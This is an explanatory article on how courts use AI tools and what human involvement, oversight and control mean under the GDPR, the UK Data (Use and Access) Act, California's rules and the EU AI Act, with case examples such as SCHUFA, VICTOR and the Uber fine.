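# Human involvement, human oversight and human control: the judge's role when courts use AI

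## How AI tools enter a judge's decision, and what the three terms describe

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that judges, clerks and stenographers once did. Software transcribes hearings, sorts new filings, searches case law, summarises evidence, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend and drafts judgments. A judge still issues the decision, as laws and court policies on AI generally require. The terms they use for this requirement are human involvement, human oversight and human control. Lawmakers often treat these terms as interchangeable. Whether they are matters to a judge, because each term can carry its own duties.

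Adjudication means deciding a legal dispute by hearing the parties, finding the facts, applying the law and giving reasons. Most of the software discussed here is decision support, which gives the judge a score, summary, recommendation or draft and leaves the formal decision to the judge.

### The steps of a case and the tools at each

| Step | What the court does | Tools that act here |
|---|---|---|
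| Receiving the case | Registers the claim, checks formal requirements, assigns a judge | Classification, triage, automatic allocation |
| Finding facts | Hears witnesses, reads evidence, settles what happened | Transcription, translation, evidence search, summaries |
| Finding and applying law | Identifies the rules and precedents and fits them to the facts | Legal search, research assistants that answer questions |
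| Deciding | Chooses the outcome | Risk scores, outcome predictions, sentencing and compensation calculators |
| Giving reasons | Explains the outcome to the parties and any higher court | Draft judgments, editing tools |
| Signing | Adopts the text as the court's decision | Normally none |

Judges move back and forth between these steps, and one product may serve several of them.

Intake can affect the result of a case, even though it looks clerical. Brazil's Supreme Court has a system called VICTOR that helps to assess whether an appeal is admissible. The task takes a person 44 minutes on average and VICTOR a couple of seconds, according to *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly by the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. The report also describes a dispute over Poland's automated system for assigning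 cases to judges, which in a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and other judges few or none. The source code was not public, and in February 2025 a Warsaw court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

At the fact-finding step, a transcript is fairly safe, since court staff can check it against the recording. A summary is harder to check, because the judge reads it instead of the original. Judges also put factual questions to chatbots. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, a journal article, recounts that in June 2024 a Dutch court, the Rechtbank Gelderland, acknowledged using ChatGPT to help assess damages. The court wanted estimates of how long solar panels last and what electricity costs.

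Legal research tools can give a judge false authority. In a study published in June 2025, which Satterthwaite cites, specialist products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated (gave false or unsupported answers) between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The products now use newer models, so the figures are better evidence of the kind of error than of its current rate.

Other tools can directly influence the outcome of a case. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used in sentencing, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend from data about past defendants. ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Some tools also draft text. One Bulgarian model looks for recurring patterns in decisions that judges have selected, predicts outcomes and drafts judicial acts. It is listed in a public register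 of court technology run by the CEPEJ, the efficiency of justice commission of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the EU.

CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) puts the register at 176 tools, not all of them AI. The CEPEJ sorts them into eight categories:

- document search and review
- online dispute resolution
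- prediction of litigation outcomes
- decision support
- anonymisation
- triage, allocation and workflow
- recording, transcription and translation
- information services for the public

Of the 51 tools added in 2025, 33 provide decision support, which ranges from summarising texts to calculating scales for sentencing. Many tools fall into two categories, so the counts overlap. Even so, the new tools are largely for the judge's own work, whereas the earlier ones were mostly for general digitalisation.

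A tool's place in the table does not reliably show how much it influences a decision. Satterthwaite argues that in practice it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist from tools that interfere in the decision. A summary that plays down one piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it. Software that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning after the judge has made up her mind. We therefore learn very little from the claim that AI only assisted unless we also know what the judge did with the output.

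### Involvement, oversight and control

Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and a program rates the defendant's risk of absconding at eight out of ten.

Involvement describes how a particular decision came about. It covers whether the judge read the file, heard the defendant, weighed the score against what she heard, and could have decided differently. The evidence for it comes from that case alone, so a perfect record in the next hundred cases would not make up for a lack of involvement in that one.

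Oversight describes how people supervise the system for as long as the court uses it. Someone has to know what the program does badly, notice when its scores start to drift, and be able to correct, override or stop it. That person may be the judge, but could equally be a court administrator who knows nothing about the defendant's case.

Control means power over the tool and the outcome. Whoever chose the program and set the threshold at which a score counts as high has power over the tool. The judge may or may not be free to decide without opening the score. If she must give a superior written reasons for departing from a score of eight but needs none to follow it, she has less power over the outcome than her signature suggests.

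These are working definitions, and legal texts do not keep to them. A recital in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, explains human oversight as functioning that people can "appropriately" control and oversee, which makes control part of what oversight means. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal portal In Principle, goes further and describes the essence of oversight as keeping intellectual and factual control over the process.

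The European institutions also vary their wording when they write about courts, as the instruments collected in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* show. The European Commission wrote in 2020 that final decision-making must remain "human-driven". The European Parliament asked that year for the possibility of a meaningful human review. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, stated that a human being must always make the court's decision. A judge who signs an AI draft after skimming it has arguably met the Council's formula, and perhaps the Commission's, but it is much more doubtful that she has carried out a meaningful review. One therefore has to look at what triggers a rule, whom it binds and which acts it requires, because the rule's label does not show what it demands.

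### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and policymakers use a second set of terms for the same subject. A European Commission expert group used these terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and *In Principle* plainly defines the three models they describe.

*Human in the loop* means that the process cannot finish unless a person takes an active and conscious part in it. Drafting is the usual court example. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 judges in ten American states in October and November 2025. Some of these early adopters use generative AI, which produces text on request, to summarise lengthy filings or draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The draft has no legal force until the judge adopts it. The order of events matters, because a judge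 who reads the draft before deciding the case has taken advice from the tool, rather than only using it to write up a decision already made.

A *human on the loop* monitors a process that can run by itself. Satterthwaite reports that some states have begun to use, or are considering, automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume disputes such as air passenger complaints. If the judge monitors the results and picks out unusual ones, she is on the loop. If she must approve each decision before it is issued, she is in the loop. "Supervision" could describe either arrangement, but a passenger with an unusual claim would fare quite differently under each.

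A *human in command* decides whether, when and how to use the system, without necessarily following individual cases. In an institutional example from England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, guides senior judges who work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice on how to adopt, oversee and review AI tools. It limits AI to supporting judicial decision-making. In this sense, senior judges and officials are in command, rather than the judge in an ordinary county court case.

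People also use the term *human out of the loop* for a process that runs to its end with nobody taking part or watching. The CEPEJ has had no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision in the justice systems it follows. Its register relies mainly on reports from a network of national correspondents, so the lack of reports does not prove that no such cases exist.

The expert group presented all three of its models as forms of oversight, but only the monitoring model is oversight in the narrow sense. Active participation in a particular decision is involvement as defined above, and the power to decide whether to use a system at all is control. A court that keeps "a human in the loop" as its oversight measure may therefore have nobody monitoring the system.

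### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and accept it without enough checking. It can affect even someone who is working hard. Rubber-stamping is the act of approving an output as a formality, without examining it closely enough to be able to disagree.

The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A judge may read every page of a draft and still adopt its mistake, because the draft looked authoritative and she read it looking for confirmation. Another judge may thoroughly distrust the software but still sign forty routine orders in a morning because he has forty more to get through that afternoon. Training might help the first judge, but the second needs more time or fewer cases.

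The standard remedy for both is to have the judge verify the output, but Satterthwaite calls such verification a myth in many settings. A judge cannot look inside an opaque model to see whether flawed data shaped its answer. She can check some outputs by redoing the work, but that uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. The point about time seems overstated as a general rule, since confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute, while finding it may have taken an hour. It holds much better for summaries of evidence, which a judge can fully check only by reading the evidence.

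UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has pointed to a less obvious effect of AI tools on the reasons a judge gives. Once judges normally follow a tool's output, a judge who departs from it may explain why she did so, when she should be explaining why the party won or lost.

### How common AI use in courts is

The newest survey is American. For Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published in August, the institute and the National Center for State Courts questioned 116 judges and other staff of state, county and municipal courts. An overwhelming majority already use AI in their work in some way, mostly through public platforms such as ChatGPT. Just over 10 per cent said that their court had built AI tools into its operations or workflows. About half reported that their court has an AI policy, guiding principles or a governance committee,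 and 39 per cent that it offers training. With 116 respondents in very different jobs these percentages are rough, but the gap between personal and institutional use is too wide to be an accident of sampling. Much of the AI in these courts arrived because individuals opened a browser. (A UNESCO survey in 2023 found a similar gap at an earlier stage: up to 44 per cent of judicial operators had used AI for work, and 9 per cent said that their organisation had issued guidelines.)

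Federal judges in the United States look more cautious. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 of them in December 2025 and got 112 replies. More than 60 per cent had used an AI tool in judicial work at least occasionally, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily, and they favoured products made for lawyers. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 per cent. Few reported the uses closest to the decision: 4.5 per cent used AI to inform decisions, 1.8 per cent to draft documents filed in cases and 1.8 per cent to make decisions. The question was answered by 110 judges, so 1.8 per cent is two people. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply, or less willing to admit using it.

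*Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), a survey by the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, the council that supervises Brazil's courts, found 157 AI projects in 43 courts, 92 of them in regular use. Courts could name several tasks for each project, and they named summarising 69 times, classification 59 times and triage 19 times. Fifty-six projects generate text, including draft orders and judgments. Only seven of the 157 projects had a risk rating above "low", so at least 49 of the text-generating projects were rated low or had no rating that the court could report.

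All such figures probably understate use inside a judge's own office. Fifteen of the federal judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they do not use AI in their work, although they had already ticked AI tools that they use for it. Several did not know whether their staff use it. One judge heard about a law clerk's experiment with a chatbot because the clerk mentioned it. Out of curiosity, the clerk had asked the chatbot to write a memo on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

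## Human involvement: when a decision counts as automated

Under data protection law, a decision is solely automated if nobody takes a real part in making it, and the person it affects then gets extra protection. If someone does take a real part, the law treats it as an ordinary human decision, even if software helped. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data.

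*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule against solely automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive turned this into a general right in 1995, and the GDPR has carried it forward since May 2018. The best-known recent cases concern a credit agency and a ride-hailing company, so anyone applying the rule to a judge now has to reason from cases about rather different decision-makers.

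### Article 22 step by step

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. A program that rates a defendant's risk of absconding therefore profiles the defendant.

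Three conditions must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The GDPR does not define "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the word a broad meaning that can cover the mere calculation of a probability about someone.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a benefit. A court's judgment has such an effect almost by definition, so disputes about final rulings will nearly always be about whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. The effects of earlier steps are less clear. Software that sends a claim to a slower track may or may not affect the claimant significantly, depending on how long she waits and what she loses in the meantime.

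Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, and where the person explicitly consents. Courts could realistically rely only on legal authorisation, because they have no contract with the parties and someone facing a court's powers can hardly consent freely. The authorising law must lay down safeguards. Court files often contain data on health, ethnicity and other sensitive matters. Under a stricter rule, automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

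Article 22 is worded as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. This particularly helps litigants, because a party who does not know that a program decided her case cannot object.

Where a contract or consent makes an automated decision lawful, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. Human intervention differs from human involvement in its timing. Involvement happens before the decision takes effect and keeps it outside Article 22. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, explains that intervention comes afterwards, when the person asks for a review. The original decision still counts as automated.

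A Dutch case against Uber shows why the timing of human review can matter. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The Dutch data protection authority investigated after complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, and fined the company €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed, so the authority's decision may not stand.

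A right of appeal is a poor fit for the human intervention that Article 22 requires, although a state that automated its small claims might argue that it is enough. The intervention must come from the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, and an appeal normally goes to a different court. Appeals may also require a fee or permission, or exclude questions of fact.

### How much the human has to do

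The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer simply signs off on every score, the decision still falls under Article 22.

A judge nearly always has the authority to change the decision, but her competence is less certain, because legal training does not cover what a risk score leaves out. The guidelines would also apply to a judge who signs forty routine orders in a morning, however senior she is. It is hard to prove whether a judge thought about a case, because judges deliberate in private. Outsiders have mostly had to infer it from the written reasons, which are weaker evidence now that software can draft them too.

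### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

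The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A computer had plainly produced the score, so the harder issue was whether a score that merely prepares someone else's decision could itself be a decision with significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role, and that calculating it therefore counted as a decision in itself.

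The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally does not have the information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner related the judgment to AI on the day it was issued, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others to take.

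### A judge who follows a risk score

Suppose a judge detains nearly every defendant whom a company's program scores at eight or above. The program calculates the score from the defendant's data without human help. Because a high score almost always leads to detention, the calculation itself is an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. A law must then authorise the calculation and set out safeguards, and whoever produces the score must explain how the calculation works.

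This can follow even if the judge's own ruling is not automated. She may have read the file, heard the defendant and understood the tool, and still have given the score decisive weight. What she did matters for the involvement test, but SCHUFA concerns how much the score influenced the outcome. A court that trained its judges well and gave them plenty of time could therefore satisfy the involvement test while using a score that has no legal basis.

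The finding about banks concerned only insufficient scores, so it would probably be enough that the judge nearly always orders detention after a high score, such as an eight, even if she treats a low score, such as a two, with suspicion.

The comparison with banks has limits, because a judge who agrees with a program has not necessarily relied on it. If a defendant has missed four hearings, the program will probably give him a high score, and a sensible judge may well detain him even without the program. To tell agreement from reliance, one would need cases in which the score and the file support different decisions.

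The CJEU also did not define "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, it relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do, and the question was fairly easy because they followed the score in "almost all cases". The ruling does not settle whether a decision counts as automated when a judge follows the score in seven cases out of ten. Experiments and court data are needed to show whether judges follow scores that closely.

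Who holds the formula also matters. The CJEU was concerned that the company knew the method and the bank did not. A court that buys scores from a vendor with a secret formula is in much the same position as the bank. A justice ministry that built the program itself could explain it, so this concern would carry much less weight. The ministry would still be responsible for an automated decision if the judge's role was a formality.

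### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". EU regulators had supplied the word "meaningful" in guidelines, and the UK has now written it into law.

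The act also reversed the default, so an organisation may now take significant decisions by machine if it provides safeguards, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data. An organisation with only a token human reviewer often broke the old prohibition. Now it must usually give the person information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

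Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The act does not specify whether more profiling makes a decision more or less likely to count as automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. A judge who relies on a risk score, which is pure profiling, would therefore have to show more work of her own than one who relies on a transcript.

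Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for law enforcement. They use the same test but apply only to decisions with adverse effects, so they would cover an automated decision to detain a defendant but not one to release him. An authority can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing a legal procedure, but it must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A government with a large backlog could be tempted to define the term broadly.

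The fullest account of what the human has to do is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from 31 March. The ICO wrote its five criteria for organisations in general. For the judge with the risk score, they would come to something like this:

| What the human should do or have | What that would mean for the judge |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | Examine the score before she rules, while release is still possible |
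| Be able to influence the outcome | Work under no rule or practice that settles the result once the score is in |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Be free to release a defendant who scores eight |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Know what the score measures, on whom the developers tested it and where it tends to fail |
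| Take into account the relevant data and factors | Read the file and hear the defendant, as well as looking at the number |

The human should apply these criteria in every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how she took part. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. This is a problem for the high-volume air passenger claims that Satterthwaite describes, because a judge on the loop would be involved only in the claims she pulled out for review, and the rest would be solely automated.

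Judges would probably fail the training criterion more often than any other. Only a minority of respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's American survey reported AI training at their court, and a general course may not cover the tool a judge uses. British courts may do better, but they would have to do much better for most judges to meet the criterion.

The ICO has not yet issued the final version of its guidance on AI and automated decisions. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice. It was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November, as Rijo reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

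### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

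This definition is shorter than the ICO's list and easier to check. The hardest requirement for a judge is knowing how to interpret the output. On a scale that ranks defendants against one another, a score of eight shows how a defendant ranks, not that eight in ten such defendants abscond. A judge who misread the score this way would fail the Californian test, however carefully she had read the file. She might still satisfy the Working Party's guidelines, since she had the power to decide otherwise and took the rest of the evidence seriously.

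The rules bind businesses, not courts, so Californian judges can disregard them. A court writing its own AI policy could still reasonably borrow the definition.

### How far these rules reach courts

The GDPR applies to the activities of courts, although EU or national law may specify how they process personal data. Recital 20 sets this out, and the CJEU quoted it in case C-313/23.

Criminal cases mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. It also bans solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects, unless a law authorises them and provides at least for human intervention. The directive would therefore apply to a judge's decision to detain a defendant, while the GDPR would apply to an award of damages. SCHUFA interpreted only the GDPR, so applying it to risk scores in criminal courts requires an argument by analogy, which is a good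 one because the two texts are similar.

Courts differ most from companies in how the rules are enforced. Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts that are acting in their judicial capacity. *The supervision of personal data in the courts and certain statutory bodies*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that the purpose is to protect judicial independence. The Law Enforcement Directive has the same bar in its chapter on *Independent supervisory authorities*. The Dutch authority that fined Uber therefore could not fine a Dutch court for deciding cases in the same way.

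Ireland fills the gap through section 157 of its *Data Protection Act 2018* (Law Reform Commission, 2018), under which the Chief Justice assigns a judge to supervise the courts' judicial data processing and handle complaints. In countries without such an arrangement, a litigant may have to raise the point on appeal, before judges who may use the same software.

SCHUFA may give regulators a way around Article 55(3), which protects courts but not the companies that sell to them. If the score is itself the decision and the vendor is the controller that makes it, a regulator could act against the vendor without reviewing what any judge did. This would depend largely on the arrangement between the court and the vendor, because a vendor that only processes data on the court's instructions is not the controller.

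Lawmakers can also narrow the rights themselves. Article 23 of the GDPR lets EU or national law restrict Article 22, among other provisions, to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. A litigant's protection can therefore differ from one member state to the next.

In the UK, the 2018 act bars the ICO from supervising judges, courts and tribunals acting in their judicial capacity. It also exempts their judicial data processing from most individual rights, including the right of access to one's data. As originally enacted, the exemption did not cover the rules on automated decisions. A British litigant may therefore have safeguards against a fully automated ruling, but no regulator to enforce them and no right of access to data that could show the ruling was automated.

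The EU may yet change Article 22. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The existing text therefore remained in force. The Commission's proposal would let a business automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have taken it, but this would hardly affect courts.

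### What a party loses when the judge takes part

All the special protections depend on a finding that no human took a real part in the decision. If a state lets a program decide small debt claims by itself, under a law with proper safeguards, the debtor must be told that a program is deciding. She can demand meaningful information about its logic, and since the CJEU's February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22, this must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. An organisation that claims trade secrecy cannot simply refuse, as Rijo notes, but must submit its claim to the competent authority or a court. The debtor can also give her side, have a human review the decision and contest the outcome.

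The protections for automated decisions no longer apply if the state adds a judge who reads the file, considers the program's recommendation and adopts it. The same program may influence the outcome almost as much as it did without her, but Article 22 does not require anyone to tell the debtor that it was used.

The GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and fairness, still give her some protection, and a court must hear her, give reasons and usually allow some form of appeal. Those procedural rights are stronger than anything in Article 22, but only if she has been shown the recommendation, because otherwise she cannot dispute it.

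The rule needs a cut-off, because otherwise a judge who used a spreadsheet to add up interest might have to explain its logic to the parties. But the rule applies either fully or not at all, even though a recommendation can influence a judge to varying degrees. SCHUFA brings the cases of strongest reliance back under Article 22. If a judge gives the recommendation real weight without letting it settle the case, as a conscientious judge is supposed to do with decision support, neither the involvement test nor SCHUFA protects the debtor.

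The cut-off also gives organisations a reason to describe their software as an aid. Many classify their systems as "decision support", according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. The ICO infers in the assessment that true automated decision-making is uncommon because many systems keep a human involved. Its own evidence from recruitment suggests otherwise. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the regulator gathered information from more than 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, many of them called their tools decision support, but there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, so the wider market may well be worse.

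The CEPEJ gives the same label to most of the court tools it registered in 2025. The label is no better as evidence of what judges do than it was of what employers do.

The rules on automated decisions treat the judge as a participant in the decision. They require only that she apply her own judgment to the case before the ruling takes effect. She does not have to find out whether the program has been overrating young defendants for months, or be able to switch it off. Those requirements belong to human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs.

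## Human oversight: the duty to watch a system and step in

The EU AI Act treats a high-risk AI system much as older EU laws treat a lift or a toy. The maker must design it so that people can use it safely, and whoever uses it must follow the instructions. Human oversight is one of these safety requirements. It covers the system as a whole, so it applies before the first claim comes in and for as long as the software runs. A judge who handles one case carefully does not satisfy it, because the same program may be making mistakes in other judges' cases.

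Only high-risk systems carry this requirement, and for court tools it takes effect on 2 December 2027.

### What the provider has to build

The main rule is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In a court, the risk is mostly to fundamental rights, such as liberty and a fair trial. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the act, gives the rule's wording as of 27 July 2026, after this year's amendments.

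The aim of human oversight extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells drafting software to overloaded courts can surely foresee that some judges will sign drafts they have barely read. Having told them not to in the manual would be a weak defence.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore leave much of the oversight to the court. If a program drafts judgments in small claims, for example, the provider might prevent it from drafting when a claim fits none of its templates, or hide the draft until the judge has opened the evidence. The provider might leave the court to limit how many drafts one judge handles in a day.

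Whatever the mix, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The overseer of the drafting program might need to know that its developers tested it on unpaid invoices but hardly at all on tenancy deposits.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.
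- Interpret the output correctly. If the program highlights a citation, the overseer should know whether it has checked that the case exists.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar. This reads as if lawmakers had factory machines in mind, but a court needs an equivalent. If the drafting stops on a Tuesday, somebody has to pick up the waiting claims before deadlines pass.

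Article 14 requires providers to make these things possible, but it does not require anyone to do them. An overseer who never overrides a draft does not breach the article, even if half the drafts are wrong.

Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a system's remote identification of someone from their face or other biometric data until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU lawmakers could have set a comparable rule for draft judgments, but Article 14 contains none.

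### What the court has to do

The court's own duties as a deployer are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires it to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The court may organise its staff as it likes, so the overseer could be the deciding judge or somebody else.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, and some followed its recommendations uncritically. In Poland, job-centre advisers had formal authority to override a program that sorted unemployed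 people into categories, but they had too much work, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A court could easily reproduce the Polish problem by asking judges to explain to the court president every departure from a draft.

Article 26 also contains the nearest thing to a duty to step in. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must stop using the system for the time being and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty falls on the court as an institution. A judge who notices that the drafting program keeps overlooking part-payments can correct the error in her own cases, but her colleagues benefit only if there is someone to whom she can report it.

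Courts must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months may be too short, since appeals often take longer than that to be heard.

A deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III must also inform people if the system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This duty applies even when a judge takes a real part in the decision, so it helps the debtor from the previous section, whom nobody otherwise had to tell about the program. It covers only natural persons, so a company that owed the same debt would have no such right.

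Enforcement is as delicate under the act as under the GDPR. Article 74(8) gives supervision of court tools to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, but forbids them to interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. These supervisors can presumably demand the provider's technical documentation, but it is much less clear that they could order a court to replace an overseer who is also a judge.

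### Which court tools count as high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk tools. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI systems meant to help a judicial authority establish and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the case before it. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The system must be for use by the court or on its behalf, so a law firm's research tool falls outside the category, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes, even if it helped write a brief that persuades the judge.

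Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. A program that scores a defendant's risk of absconding would probably fall within point 8(a) if a judge uses it to decide on release, and it could not be exempt because the score is a profile.

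The European Commission has worked through a series of court examples. The main ones come out as follows.

| What the tool does | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims, or orders to pay an undisputed debt | High-risk | It helps apply the law to the facts and is too close to the decision for an exemption |
| Analyses the facts, picks precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It assists with the core judicial task |
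| Extracts facts, finds similar cases and proposes text for the decision | High-risk | The functions count together, even if one alone might be exempt |
| Recommends whether a case is admissible | High-risk, unless it makes only technical checks | It makes a substantive assessment |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt | The task is narrow and preparatory |
| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt | It improves completed human work |
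| Transcribes hearings | Not covered | It does not analyse or evaluate |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not covered | It is a search engine |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered | It organises material without drawing conclusions |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialisation | Not covered | The task is administrative |

Human review does not take a tool out of the high-risk category. The Commission expressly includes an admissibility tool whose recommendations court staff check later. On this reading, a European version of VICTOR, the Brazilian system that helps assess appeals, would be high-risk unless it only made technical checks. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a human's real participation removes the special protection.

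Small differences in what a system does can change whether it is exempt. Transcription software raises a more serious concern if it also summarises the parties' key arguments. The check on a finished draft is exempt only if all it does is list gaps. If it suggests how the judge should answer a factual question, or assesses a witness's credibility, it is influencing the decision.

The chronology example is the least convincing. A judge who reads a timeline of 40 events drawn from 3,000 pages will tend to build the case around those 40. Someone or something has to decide which events are worth including, yet the Commission assumes that a tool can organise evidence without evaluating it. Satterthwaite's point about summaries applies equally to chronologies.

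These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission issued for consultation in May. No final version had appeared by September, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

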